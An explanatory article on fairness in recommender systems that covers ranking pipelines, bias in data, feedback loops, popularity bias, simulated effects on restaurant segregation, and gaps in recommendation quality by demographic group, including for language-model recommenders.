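# Fairness in Recommender Systems: Algorithmic Bias, Exploited Cognitive Biases and Unequal Access to Options

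## What does a recommender system do, and whom can it treat unfairly?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next song on a streaming service and the products on a shop's front page. They also pick many of the job vacancies, flats and possible partners that people see when they search. Their use grew quickly in the 1990s, when the internet began to offer people far more material than they could sift themselves.

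For a long time, researchers assumed that recommenders were beneficial because they help customers find what they want, and the business profits as a result. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues recount in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) that researchers have only recently paid much attention to the harm that recommendations can do, and to whom.

### One request from start to finish

Instagram's Explore page, where people discover new photos and videos, is a good example because its owner, Meta, has described in some detail how it works. When someone opens the page, the system has to choose from billions of posts almost instantly. According to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), it could score every post if it had unlimited computing power. Because it doesn't, it narrows the posts down in stages.

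In the first stage, retrieval, the system gathers posts by accounts the person has engaged with, posts similar to ones they have liked or saved, and posts that are popular nearby. One method uses two neural networks. The first turns the system's data about the user into a list of numbers, and the second does the same for each post. Training brings the two lists close together when that kind of user tends to engage with that kind of post, so the system can look up the posts whose lists are closest to the user's. According to Meta's page *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, retrieval produces up to 1,500 posts.

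A light model cuts these to 100. A heavier model then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in dozens of ways, including liking it, saving it, commenting on it, looking at it for more than five seconds or clicking "Not Interested".

All those predictions have to become a single order. In 2023 Meta used a weighted sum:

*value = (click weight × chance of a click) + (like weight × chance of a like) − (see-less weight × chance of a "see less") + …*

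The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a like, and another has 20% and 10%. If a like counts the same as a click, the first post scores higher, 0.35 to 0.30. If a like counts as four clicks, the second scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. The right weight can't be determined from data, however much there is. People at the company tune the weights to serve the company's goals.

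The last step, re-ranking, reorders the list to meet another goal. On Explore, it removes or demotes potentially harmful posts and keeps one author's posts from appearing in a row. A fairness target could be added at this step. The user then taps some posts in the grid and scrolls past others. The system logs these responses and trains on them, and Meta's engineers wrote that they could retrain their ranking models every hour. Recommendations therefore shape the behavior that trains the next recommendations, a cycle called a feedback loop.

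If retrieval misses an item, the later stages cannot recommend it, however fair they are. The log records responses only to items the system showed.

Some companies now combine the stages in one model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a test at Yandex Music in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers that followed them, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. Combining the stages is still unusual. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), generative recommenders, which produce recommendations directly, much as a language model produces words, most commonly do only the retrieval.

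### Predicting one person's taste from other people's

The classic way to predict a response is collaborative filtering, which uses the behavior of similar users. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described an early and influential version for Usenet, a huge collection of online discussion groups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted the scores they had not yet given, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again.

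Their method works like this on some invented film ratings:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

To predict how Ana would rate Film D, the system compares her ratings with Ben's and Chloe's on the three films that all of them have rated. Ben's scores rise and fall with Ana's, a correlation of +1, while Chloe's move the opposite way, a correlation of −1. Each person's average on those three films is 3. Ben rated Film D two points above his average, which gives a signal of +2. Chloe rated it one point below hers, but because her taste runs opposite to Ana's, this gives a signal of +1. The two signals average 1.5, so Ana's predicted rating is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

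The calculation uses no information about the film itself, whereas content-based methods look for items with features like those the user chose before. Its accuracy for Ana depends on whether the data contain enough people whose tastes are related to hers. The calculation also needs some history from Ana. When Resnick and colleagues tried an early version on four people, all four said the predictions matched their interests fairly closely, but only after a start-up period.

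Star ratings are explicit feedback. Systems also infer what a person likes from implicit feedback, meaning clicks, purchases or viewing time. This inference is unreliable because people click on things for many reasons, including their position at the top of the page.

### Scoring a list of recommendations

To say that one group gets worse recommendations than another, a researcher needs to measure how well a list of recommendations matches what the user values. The usual measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each item that the user values earns credit (the gain), which is reduced more the further down the list the item appears (the discount). *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) gives the standard formula, in which the discount grows with the logarithm of the position, so an item in third place earns half of what it would earn in first, and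 an item in seventh place earns a third. Adding up the credits gives the cumulative gain, and dividing this by the total for the best possible order normalizes it to a score between 0 and 1. If a user values only one film and the system puts it third, the score is 0.5.

The division makes users easy to compare, but it can also reverse the order of two recommenders, making the worse one look better, as Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) proved in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*. In their data from a large platform, the undivided score tracked users' actual responses over time and NDCG did not, although both scores tended to favour the better system when two were compared.

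A more basic limit is that researchers mostly compute NDCG in offline tests, on logged past data. They hide some of what a user went on to choose and check whether the recommender places it near the top. Rampisela (2025) points out in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that items the user never rated or clicked usually count as irrelevant, even though the user might have loved them. A field experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a live system and records how they respond to what it shows them, but it is expensive, and few academics have a platform to run one on.

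### Bias and unfairness

Writers on this subject use "bias" for several different things.

Statistical bias in data is a systematic gap between the data and what they are supposed to represent. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so ratings overstate how much they would enjoy a film picked at random. Bias in an algorithm's output is a systematic tilt in what it recommends. The standard example is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. Cognitive bias is a systematic error or shortcut in human judgment, such as anchoring on the first number seen. One kind of bias can cause another. If people click on whatever comes first (position bias), the click log overstates the appeal of those items, and a model trained on the log will keep recommending them.

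Calling a difference unfair is a moral judgment, so measuring bias cannot by itself show that a system is unfair. Some differences may be justified. For example, Rampisela cites an argument that paying subscribers should get better recommendations than free users. A system can also be unfair without making any statistical error. If employers have long kept women out of well-paid jobs, a model that learns this pattern perfectly will continue it. Someone therefore has to say which differences are wrong and why, but in a review of more than 160 publications, Deldjoo and colleagues found that most never made clear what moral claim they were addressing or who was making it.

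### The parties

Users receive the recommendations. Providers are the people or firms behind the items, such as artists, sellers, employers and landlords. The platform runs the system and has its own aims, usually revenue or time spent on the service. Third parties are affected without taking part, like someone who receives a present that a shop's recommender helped a friend choose, or the public of a country whose news feeds spread falsehoods.

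The same person can be both a user and an item. A job seeker is a user when a site suggests vacancies and an item when the same site ranks candidates for a recruiter. The interests of users and providers are also linked. If a song never appears, listeners cannot choose it and its artist cannot reach them.

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, made the first systematic map of the ethical questions. Their literature review turned up six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and effects on society. To sort them they asked whether a system makes someone worse off or violates a right, and whether the harm is immediate or only a risk. They gave an example of each combination:

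| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is worse off | Inaccurate recommendations | Experiments on users |
| A right is violated | Unfair treatment | Leaks of sensitive information |

The table lists unfairness in the row for rights. On that view, a system that improves recommendations on average may still wrong the people it treats unfairly. This seems correct for job advertisements but is less obvious for film suggestions, where it is hard to name the right at stake.

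Their main criticism was that nearly all the work they reviewed took the point of view of the person receiving the recommendation and gave little attention to providers or society at large. They thought this led to muddled descriptions. For example, when a shop promotes unpopular items to clear its stock, calling that a "bias" in the system obscures the question of how much weight the seller's interest deserves against the buyer's. They also distrusted remedies that only give users more settings to adjust, because these shift the burden onto users and give the most protection to those who understand the technology.

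Researchers have since closed part of the gap. They now commonly separate fairness to the people who receive recommendations (user-side fairness) from fairness to those whose items the system recommends (provider-side fairness). By 2025, so much work existed on fairness between groups of items that Rampisela left it out of a thesis on measuring fairness.

### Groups and individuals

Group fairness means that different groups, such as women and men, have a similar experience. Researchers often define these groups by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or race that law or ethics forbids using to treat people differently without justification. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment. Researchers have turned both ideas into many formal criteria. Because there is no agreed way to decide which people are similar, most measures of individual fairness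 instead measure how much recommendation quality varies across all users.

A system can be fair between groups but unfair between individuals. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, had four language models recommend films, jobs and music artists. They scored the results with the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality on which 0 means perfect equality. For the films, they sorted 620 test users into 12 groups by gender, age and whether they worked. The best model scored 0.130 between groups, which is fairly equal, but 0.705 between individuals, because the groups had similar averages despite large differences within each group.

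The second number needs careful interpretation. With that model, only about 38% of users got at least one matching film in their top ten, and the rest scored zero. Some of those users must have scored zero only because they had no record of watching suggested films they would have liked, but the warning about averages still holds.

### Three ways to treat users unfairly

Some groups may get worse recommendations. For example, on a music service whose listeners are mostly in their twenties, a woman of sixty might pay the same subscription but skip many of the songs recommended to her, because the system has learned little about tastes like hers.

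A platform may exploit its users' errors of judgment. For example, a hotel site could show an expensive suite first so that the next room, which earns it the most commission, looks like a bargain. Steering means ordering or presenting options so that users choose what serves the platform rather than themselves. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that when a shop's recommendations favor its own profit, the real problem may be that customers believe the suggestions are tailored to their needs, rather than the profit itself. In that case, it becomes hard to tell unfairness from deception.

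Finally, people may have unequal access to options, meaning an unequal chance of being shown something they are eligible for in a place where they are likely to notice it. For example, two equally qualified people look for work on the same site. One sees a management post at the top of the page, while the other sees lower-paid jobs and never learns that the post existed. The usual scores can miss this, because if the second person has clicked on lower-paid jobs before and does so again, the list counts as a good match. The applicant may also be content with it.

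## How does bias enter the data and grow with retraining?

The log that a recommender trains on is an incomplete record of what people like. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes four biases that distort this log: selection, exposure, position and conformity bias. A fifth, popularity bias, appears in the recommendations and feeds back into the data through them.

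### What the log records and what it misses

Selection bias arises because people choose which items to use and rate. In the film ratings described earlier, the log contains only the opinions of people who watched each film. A horror film can have a high average rating because hardly anyone except horror fans has watched it.

Exposure bias arises because people can respond only to what they see. A missing click in the log may mean that someone rejected a film or never came across it. A system that treats missing clicks as a lack of interest will underrate the films it has rarely shown.

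People tend to favor the items they see first, which is called position bias, and may not notice others on the page. The log records the click, and usually the item's position, but not whether the person looked further down.

Conformity bias arises when people adjust their responses toward other people's. If a book's page shows an average of 4.8 stars, a reader who thought it deserved three may give it four, so the logged rating is higher than the reader's own opinion. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that this bias can reinforce itself. As people side with the majority, the data become more lopsided, and the next person sees an even larger majority.

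Popularity bias, the over-recommending of popular items, starts from a log that contains many responses to a few items and few responses to the rest. The log doesn't show how many people would have liked the rest if they had come across them. Popularity is still useful information, since many items are popular because they are good. Klimashevskaia's survey of the research in *Popularity Bias as Ethical and Technical Issue in Recommendation* found a few papers arguing that some popularity bias improves both accuracy and diversity.

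### Two equally good items

Suppose shoppers like items A and B equally, and 10% of the people who see either item click on it. A shop puts A in the first slot on its page, which all 1,000 visitors see, and B in the second, which only half of them see. The log records 100 clicks on A and 50 on B. Since both items appeared on 1,000 pages, the system infers that B is half as appealing as A. If the shop had put B first, the system would have inferred that A was half as appealing as B.

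Suppose the system now trains on this log and gives each item space in proportion to its clicks. A keeps the first slot on all 1,000 pages, but B appears on only 500. Half of those 500 visitors notice B, and 10% of those 250 click on it. The log now has 100 clicks for A and 25 for B, so B looks a quarter as appealing as A.

| Round | Pages showing B | People who see B | Clicks on B | Clicks on A | Inferred appeal of B, compared with A |
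|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 500 | 250 | 25 | 100 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 250 | 125 | about 12 | 100 | about 1/8 |

The shoppers' tastes never changed. This is the simplest form of the feedback loop, in which the system's mistake reduces the evidence that could correct it.

How fast the error grows depends on what the system counts. If it divides clicks by the number of pages an item appeared on, B scores 5% in the second round, just as in the first, so the error stays the same size, but every round adds data that seem to confirm it. To remove the error, the system would have to account for how many people look at each slot, as methods that correct clicks for position try to do.

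*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at the online fashion shop Zalando, puts the same idea into a formula. The chance of a click is the chance that the shopper notices the item multiplied by the chance that the item is relevant to them. The chance of noticing falls with the position *k* in proportion to *k*<sup>−β</sup>, where β measures the severity of the position bias. In the two-slot example, β = 1, so the second slot gets half the attention of the first, and a third slot would get one third.

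The loop does the most harm when B's score falls below the cutoff for being shown, because B then gets no clicks at all. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a system can get stuck this way. When it underestimates a user's interest in some kind of content, it shows so little of that content that the user's ordinary behavior doesn't correct the estimate.

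### Why people with unusual tastes lose most

To recommend an obscure record, a system needs data about the record and about other people who like that sort of music, and both are scarce. Without enough data, models tend to recommend what most people like. These recommendations often suit a fan of chart music but are usually wrong for someone who mainly listens to Bulgarian choirs. That person can't fix the problem just by listening more, because much of the missing data would have to come from other people.

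*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues, 2019) tested this on MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. It classed the top 20% of films by popularity as popular, then ranked users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. The bottom fifth, the "niche" users, had rated mostly unpopular films, while popular films made up more than 85% of those rated by the top fifth.

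For each group, the researchers compared the films that people had rated with the films that several algorithms recommended to them:

*popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended films − average popularity of films in users' histories) ÷ average popularity of films in users' histories*

A lift of zero means the recommendations are as mainstream as the users' own choices. Niche users had the largest lift under every algorithm, although they had rated the most films and so had given the system the most data. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) later found the same pattern among readers.

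However, the formula exaggerates the contrast. Suppose everyone gets the same list of films, which 30% of users have rated on average. Someone whose own films average 10% has a lift of 2, while someone whose own films average 20% has a lift of 0.5. Niche users would have the highest lift even if the system treated everybody identically. The same list does suit them less, but the lift doesn't measure how much less they enjoy it.

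*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) repeated the study with 3,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm and some 350,000 artists. The lift did not differ clearly between the groups, except when the algorithm recommended the most popular artists to everyone. All four personalized algorithms were worst at predicting what people with the least mainstream tastes played, with errors 3% to 8% larger than for the most mainstream listeners. Predictions were most accurate for people with moderately mainstream tastes, who had the longest listening histories, so the amount of data mattered as well as taste.

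Newer models seem to have narrowed that gap while still favoring popular artists. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) used the same 3,000 listeners and scored models on how reliably they ranked artists a person had played above artists they hadn't. The most accurate model scored 0.957 out of 1 for the least mainstream listeners and 0.961 for the most mainstream, but it recommended artists about three and a half times as popular as those in people's histories. The bias toward popular artists is therefore well established in research models, but there is weaker evidence that it makes recommendations much less accurate for people with unusual tastes.

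These studies looked at a single round of recommendations. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds on the MovieLens data. After each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendation lists, and the algorithm was retrained on the log with those picks added.

The average popularity of films in the data should rise with retraining. Suppose the log holds 900 ratings, of films with an average popularity of 200, and the system recommends films that average 220. If users add 100 ratings of recommended films, the new average is (900 × 200 + 100 × 220) ÷ 1,000 = 202, and the next model is trained on this data. The average keeps rising as long as each model recommends films that are more popular than the average in its data.

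Bias rose under all three algorithms in the simulation. Women, who had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their original mix of genres than men did. Their profiles drifted toward the average for all users, which mostly reflected men's choices. The researchers point out that only the system's record of women's tastes had changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulation made this drift easy because users picked films by their place in the list, whether or not the films suited them. Real people would presumably ignore more of the bad suggestions.

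The data biases can also combine. People mostly rate things they like, a form of selection bias known as positivity bias. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that high ratings cluster on popular items in data on films, books, restaurants and local businesses. A model trained on such data therefore gets more ratings for popular items, and those ratings tend to be higher.

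To test how much rating values matter, the team changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible rating, keeping the number of ratings the same. The algorithm then spread its recommendations over more items, but became less accurate at predicting the remaining ratings, which had the same bias.

A gentler change was to replace each rating with its rank among all the ratings of the same item, on a scale up to 100. If an item's ratings are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, a 3 becomes 60. With a standard algorithm on the film data, this raised the number of films recommended to at least one person by 48%, while NDCG, the usual score for recommendation quality, fell by 7.6%. These tests measured how evenly items appear, so they don't show whether people with unusual tastes got better lists.

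### A simulation of restaurant recommendations

Restaurants, unlike films, can fill up, and each customer changes the mix of people there. A feedback loop in restaurant recommendations can therefore affect people who never use the recommender. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulated three years of restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago.

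The simulation used phone location data that recorded where people went between October 2016 and March 2017. It included 4,000 residents in each area, and 8,000 in Chicago, with equal numbers from neighborhoods in each quarter of the income range. The simulated residents kept their real schedules, but a recommender influenced where they ate. On each food trip, it suggested up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, and the resident chose one, with higher-scoring venues more likely to be chosen. Each venue could take one and a half times the visits these residents had actually made to it that week. Once a venue was full, the system stopped suggesting it until the next week. Every week, the system retrained on the previous four months of visits, including those it had caused.

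The researchers compared four algorithms. They also ran a version of each that trained only once, to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the algorithm.

They measured two outcomes. One was the share of venues that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months. The other was income segregation, meaning how unevenly a person's time is spread across the four income groups when they are out:

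*segregation = ⅔ × (the sum, over the four groups, of the gap between the person's exposure to that group and 25%)*

The score is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. A person whose company is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the four groups scores 0.27, close to the real average of 0.291 in Boston. These were the results there:

| How the system ranks venues | Accuracy (NDCG) | Segregation | Venues with no visits | Venues with no visits, without retraining |
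|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| By similarity to places they have visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| By the visits of similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| By where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| At random | – | 0.163 | 3.0% | – |
| No recommender (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – | – |

Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents, compared with 5% to 30% without retraining. Retraining therefore accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss, depending on the area and the algorithm. For the first row, the calculation is (45.8 − 15.1) ÷ 45.8 = 67%. Retraining has this effect because the cutoff removes a venue from the training data after four months without a visit, and the system then stops suggesting it.

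The algorithm that sends people back to places they already know was the most accurate in every area. It was also the most segregating, leaving people 15% to 21% more segregated than they really were. Residents of the poorest neighborhoods, already the most segregated group, became more so. In Boston, their segregation score rose from 0.360 to 0.413. A company that chose among these algorithms by the usual offline test would pick this one, because that test scores algorithms on how well they predict where people went before.

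Besides the problem with the accuracy test, a method can do well on one of the two harms and badly on the other. Ranking venues by the visits of similar people, a descendant of the 1994 GroupLens method, reduced segregation but left the most venues without visitors. It mixed people by sending them to the same places, and the venues that lost out were mostly in neighborhoods that already had few visits. Weng and colleagues also stress that poorer neighborhoods lost more, but that effect was small. After they controlled for how busy a neighborhood was, a one-standard-deviation rise in its income meant only 8% lower odds of a venue going unvisited.

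They then tested a remedy that leaves the algorithm in place and re-ranks its list toward less popular venues:

*new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus, where bonus = 1 ÷ log(2 + recent visitors)*

Both parts are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength. Before rescaling, a venue with no recent visitors gets more than six times the bonus of a venue with 98. In Boston, the researchers used the largest λ they had tested that lowered the accuracy score by no more than 15%. The number of venues without visits fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth. Under the most accurate algorithm, it fell from 21% to 13% above the real level.

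Because people often avoid restaurants where few customers are like them, the team also checked whether the re-ranking pushed residents into such places. The share of a person's venues where at least half of the customers belonged to their own income group rose under three algorithms and fell by 8% under the algorithm that looks for similar places.

A more personal remedy, which matched each person's suggestions to the share of less popular venues in their own history, reduced the number of unvisited venues by only 9% at best. Most people's histories contain few of the less popular venues, so lists matched to those histories do too. This is also a problem for the popularity lift, which treats a match with the user's history as fair. If earlier recommendations have narrowed that history, a lift of zero preserves the narrowing.

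### What a simulation cannot establish

A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, so it is useful for comparing algorithms under the same conditions, and nobody could run this experiment for three years in four real cities. But it can't establish how large the effect is in any real city, and several of the assumptions here probably make the simulated effect too large.

In the main results, the simulated residents followed the recommender on every food trip. Weng and colleagues also tested Boston with residents following it on 25% to 75% of food trips. The algorithms ranked in the same order on segregation, but fewer venues went unvisited. Real diners also walk past new places and hear about them from friends, and real platforms can introduce venues in other ways, such as advertising. "No visits" means only that no simulated resident visited. Tens of thousands of other people in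 the data kept visiting the same venues as before, so the results aren't a forecast of closures.

Most of the algorithms are also old. In Boston the team tried one neural model, which left 17.8% of venues unvisited, fewer than any of the four main algorithms. They did not simulate language models, which people now ask for restaurant tips. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tested three language models in five US cities in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* and found that the models systematically overlooked real restaurants and invented others.

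Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that the effects of feedback loops are still poorly understood partly because existing simulations rest on unrealistic assumptions.

### Do loops behave this way on live platforms?

The clearest evidence that feedback loops operate on live platforms comes from a large short-video platform's campaign to stop people watching late at night. The platform made clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed, and raised their ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Luo and colleagues found that late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

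They attribute this to the system having shown some users too little celebrity content. The campaign produced the missing data, and the system then recommended more of the same. This is the two-slot example in reverse, because a temporary change in what people saw corrected the system's estimate of what they would watch. The correction did not necessarily benefit them.

Position bias also adds to popularity bias on a live site, though the effect was modest at Zalando. Dzhoha and colleagues corrected for position in Zalando's ranking model and compared it with the old model in a randomized test. The average popularity of the top six items was 5.7% lower with the corrected model, while shoppers' engagement and the company's financial results did not change measurably.

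Other evidence from live services suggests that popularity bias is weaker there than in simulations. For the 2022 music study, researchers also set up 12 accounts on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, played one song by each of ten artists and noted the recommendations the next day. They found no evidence that the services favored artists more popular than those they had played, although the research models did so strongly. The test was small, however, and each account had only a day's history.

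*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomized experiment at Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations reduced the variety in each person's listening by 11.51% but increased the variety across all listeners by 5.96%, because people narrowed their listening to different kinds of podcasts. Several simulations had found the opposite, with each person's choices becoming more varied but more similar to everyone else's.

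The largest experiment comes from Netflix, where Aridor, Chou and colleagues all worked at the time. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) compares two versions of the recommender on more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old version, while the other received every improvement the company made in that period. The paper measures concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of the total, so a few dominant titles produce a high score. The improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated and viewing 1.2% less concentrated, and people watched 0.37% more.

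The company's explanation fits the account of unusual tastes above. A weak model recommends hits by default when it has little evidence, while a better model can infer more from the same evidence and so does this less often. Another Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimated that returning to matrix factorization, an older kind of algorithm, would make viewing much less diverse. Simulations that use old algorithms may therefore overstate the popularity bias of the best current systems.

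However, the 2025 experiment compared better algorithms with worse ones, not retraining with no retraining, so it doesn't measure the effect of the feedback loop. The gains also went to moderately popular titles. The least popular half of the catalog gained almost nothing, because those titles still produced too little data for even the improved system to predict who would like them.

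## Which users get worse recommendations?

Recommenders may also serve groups other than people with unusual tastes badly. Researchers have compared recommendation quality by sex, age, country and activity (how much a person uses the service). Most comparisons found gaps, but the gaps depend heavily on the data and the algorithm, and the best-known results come from old data.

### How an average can hide a badly served minority

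Researchers commonly report a recommender's average score over all users, and the largest groups dominate an average. Suppose a music service has 900 listeners under 40 and 100 older ones, and it compares two models by NDCG:

| | Under 40 (900 people) | 40 and over (100 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.380 |
| New model | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.388 |

The new model has a higher average score, even though it halves the score for older listeners, because younger listeners each gain a little and there are nine times as many of them. The service would notice the older listeners' loss only if it scored the two groups separately.

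### Gaps by sex, age and country

In 2018, Michael Ekstrand and colleagues found differences in recommendation quality between men and women in both film and music data. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated and extended the test in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021). Their music data covered 358,868 Last.fm listeners, of whom 67% were men, 24% women and the rest had not stated their sex. For films, they used the same million MovieLens ratings as the popularity studies. They trained a matrix factorization model, hid a fifth of each test user's films or artists, and scored how well the model's recommendations recovered them.

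Men got higher-scoring recommendation lists than women on both datasets. Among Last.fm listeners, recommendation quality fell steadily with age when the age groups were about the same size. Listeners from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations than those from countries with few, but quality showed no such trend with a country's wealth.

The gaps by age and by a country's number of users are the best supported of these, because on Last.fm both held under all three scores the researchers tried. The sex gap on Last.fm was statistically significant only under NDCG. The paper shows the sizes of the gaps only in graphs and relies on significance tests, but even a small gap can be statistically significant when a test covers thousands of users.

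A newer test on the same film ratings found hardly any gap. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to recommend films. They hid one film that each of 4,995 people had liked, and the model included the hidden film in its ten recommendations for 12.47% of people. This rate differed by 0.45 percentage points between men and women, and by 0.69 between people under 35 and those aged 35 or over. The paper doesn't report which groups did better. With only 3,620 men and 1,375 women, chance alone could easily produce a gap of a full point between them, so the result is compatible with no gap or a modest one in either direction.

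For children, recommendation quality varies by domain rather than following a simple trend with age. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) found that standard recommenders work well for children in music, where children prefer popular items, but fail to capture their preferences in other domains.

### Why the gaps arise

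A group may get worse recommendations because it has few members, its members have short histories, their tastes are hard to predict, or the model suits them poorly. These causes often occur together, and each needs a different remedy.

The country result suggests that users in small groups get worse recommendations because collaborative filtering needs people with related tastes to learn from. The majority's data may help these users rather than harm them. When Ungruh and colleagues trained recommenders only on children's data, most of the recommenders needed mainstream users' data added back to make suitable recommendations for children.

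Giving a small group more weight in training may not help either. In 2021, Melchiorre and colleagues tried resampling the training data to reduce differences between men and women in music recommendation. Goksu and colleagues also resampled, drawing as many training examples from women as from men for film recommendation. The gap between the sexes did not shrink, and the share of people whose hidden film appeared in their recommendations fell from 12.47% to 11.32%. To balance the numbers, they had to take about 36 examples from each woman and 14 from each man, which added more examples from the same women without adding any new women to the data.

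Short histories explain more of the difference in recommendation quality than demographics do. Neophytou and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's recommendation score from their age, sex, country, activity and the popularity of what they watched or played. Activity was the best predictor on both datasets, followed by popularity, then the demographic attributes. Activity also differed by age and sex. On Last.fm, 24% of listeners aged 34 or over were in the lowest of seven activity bands, compared with 8% of those aged 19 or 20. The highest band included 16% of the men and 11% of the women.

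Such differences can create a gap even if the system treats men and women with the same history identically. Suppose heavy users score 0.5 and light users 0.3, whatever their sex. If 60% of men but only 40% of women are heavy users, men average 0.42 and women 0.38. Comparing men and women with equally long histories would remove this gap.

However, that comparison could also hide unfairness. People who get poor recommendations may use a service less, and their short histories then make the recommendations worse. Neophytou and colleagues warn of this cycle but could not test for it, because their data do not record how recommendations and use changed over time.

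The most unusual tastes are not always the hardest to predict. In the film data, people who watched more popular films got more accurate recommendations. In the music data, both the most mainstream listeners and those with the most distinctive tastes did better than people in between. Accuracy also varies among listeners outside the mainstream, so treating them as one group would hide these differences. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) found that fans of ambient music got more accurate recommendations than mainstream listeners, while fans of hard rock got the least accurate of all.

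Finally, the choice of model matters. The most accurate model in the 2022 Last.fm study almost closed the gap between mainstream and other listeners. Liem, van Ossenbruggen and Hollink helped to rerun the studies of niche users in films, music and books, and examined four reasons why the results diverge: the data, the algorithms, how researchers group users, and the method of evaluation. A gap found with one system and one set of users may therefore not carry over to another service.

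### When the request reveals who is asking

A person who asks a language model for recommendations may reveal their sex, age or race in the request. To test whether this affects the recommendations, researchers send the same request twice and change only the words that describe the user.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, gave six models a person's history of up to 20 films, books or games and asked for ten recommendations. They then changed one sentence, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They scored the change in the list from 0, for identical lists, to 1, for lists with nothing in common, with more weight on items near the top. These are the averages for the six models:

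| | Sex changed | Age changed | Race changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The models differed widely. When the stated race changed, Mistral-7B's film lists changed almost completely (0.98), while Qwen-7B's game lists barely changed (0.07).

These are large changes, but the main results include no control that rewords the request while keeping the user's identity the same. This matters because language models are sensitive to wording in general. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that typos and a switch from English to French also changed the film and music lists of Google's Gemini.

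Goksu and colleagues measured the effect of rewording. They calculated the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of films on both by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share nine films score 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82. Stating the user's sex gave an overlap of 0.83. Rewording the request without mentioning sex changed the list more, giving an overlap of 0.75, although this figure comes from a version of the model trained on differently formatted titles. The user's sex seems to have mattered no more than the phrasing for that model. It had trained on thousands of people's film histories, which may be why its lists changed less than those in the six-model test.

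Larger general-purpose models fall in between. *HALF* (2025) reports overlaps of about 0.5 between lists with and without demographic details for Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, meaning the two lists shared about two-thirds of their items. For DeepSeek-V3, the overlap was 0.30 to 0.34. Refusals distort this measure because some smaller models declined to answer minors, and an empty list overlaps with nothing.

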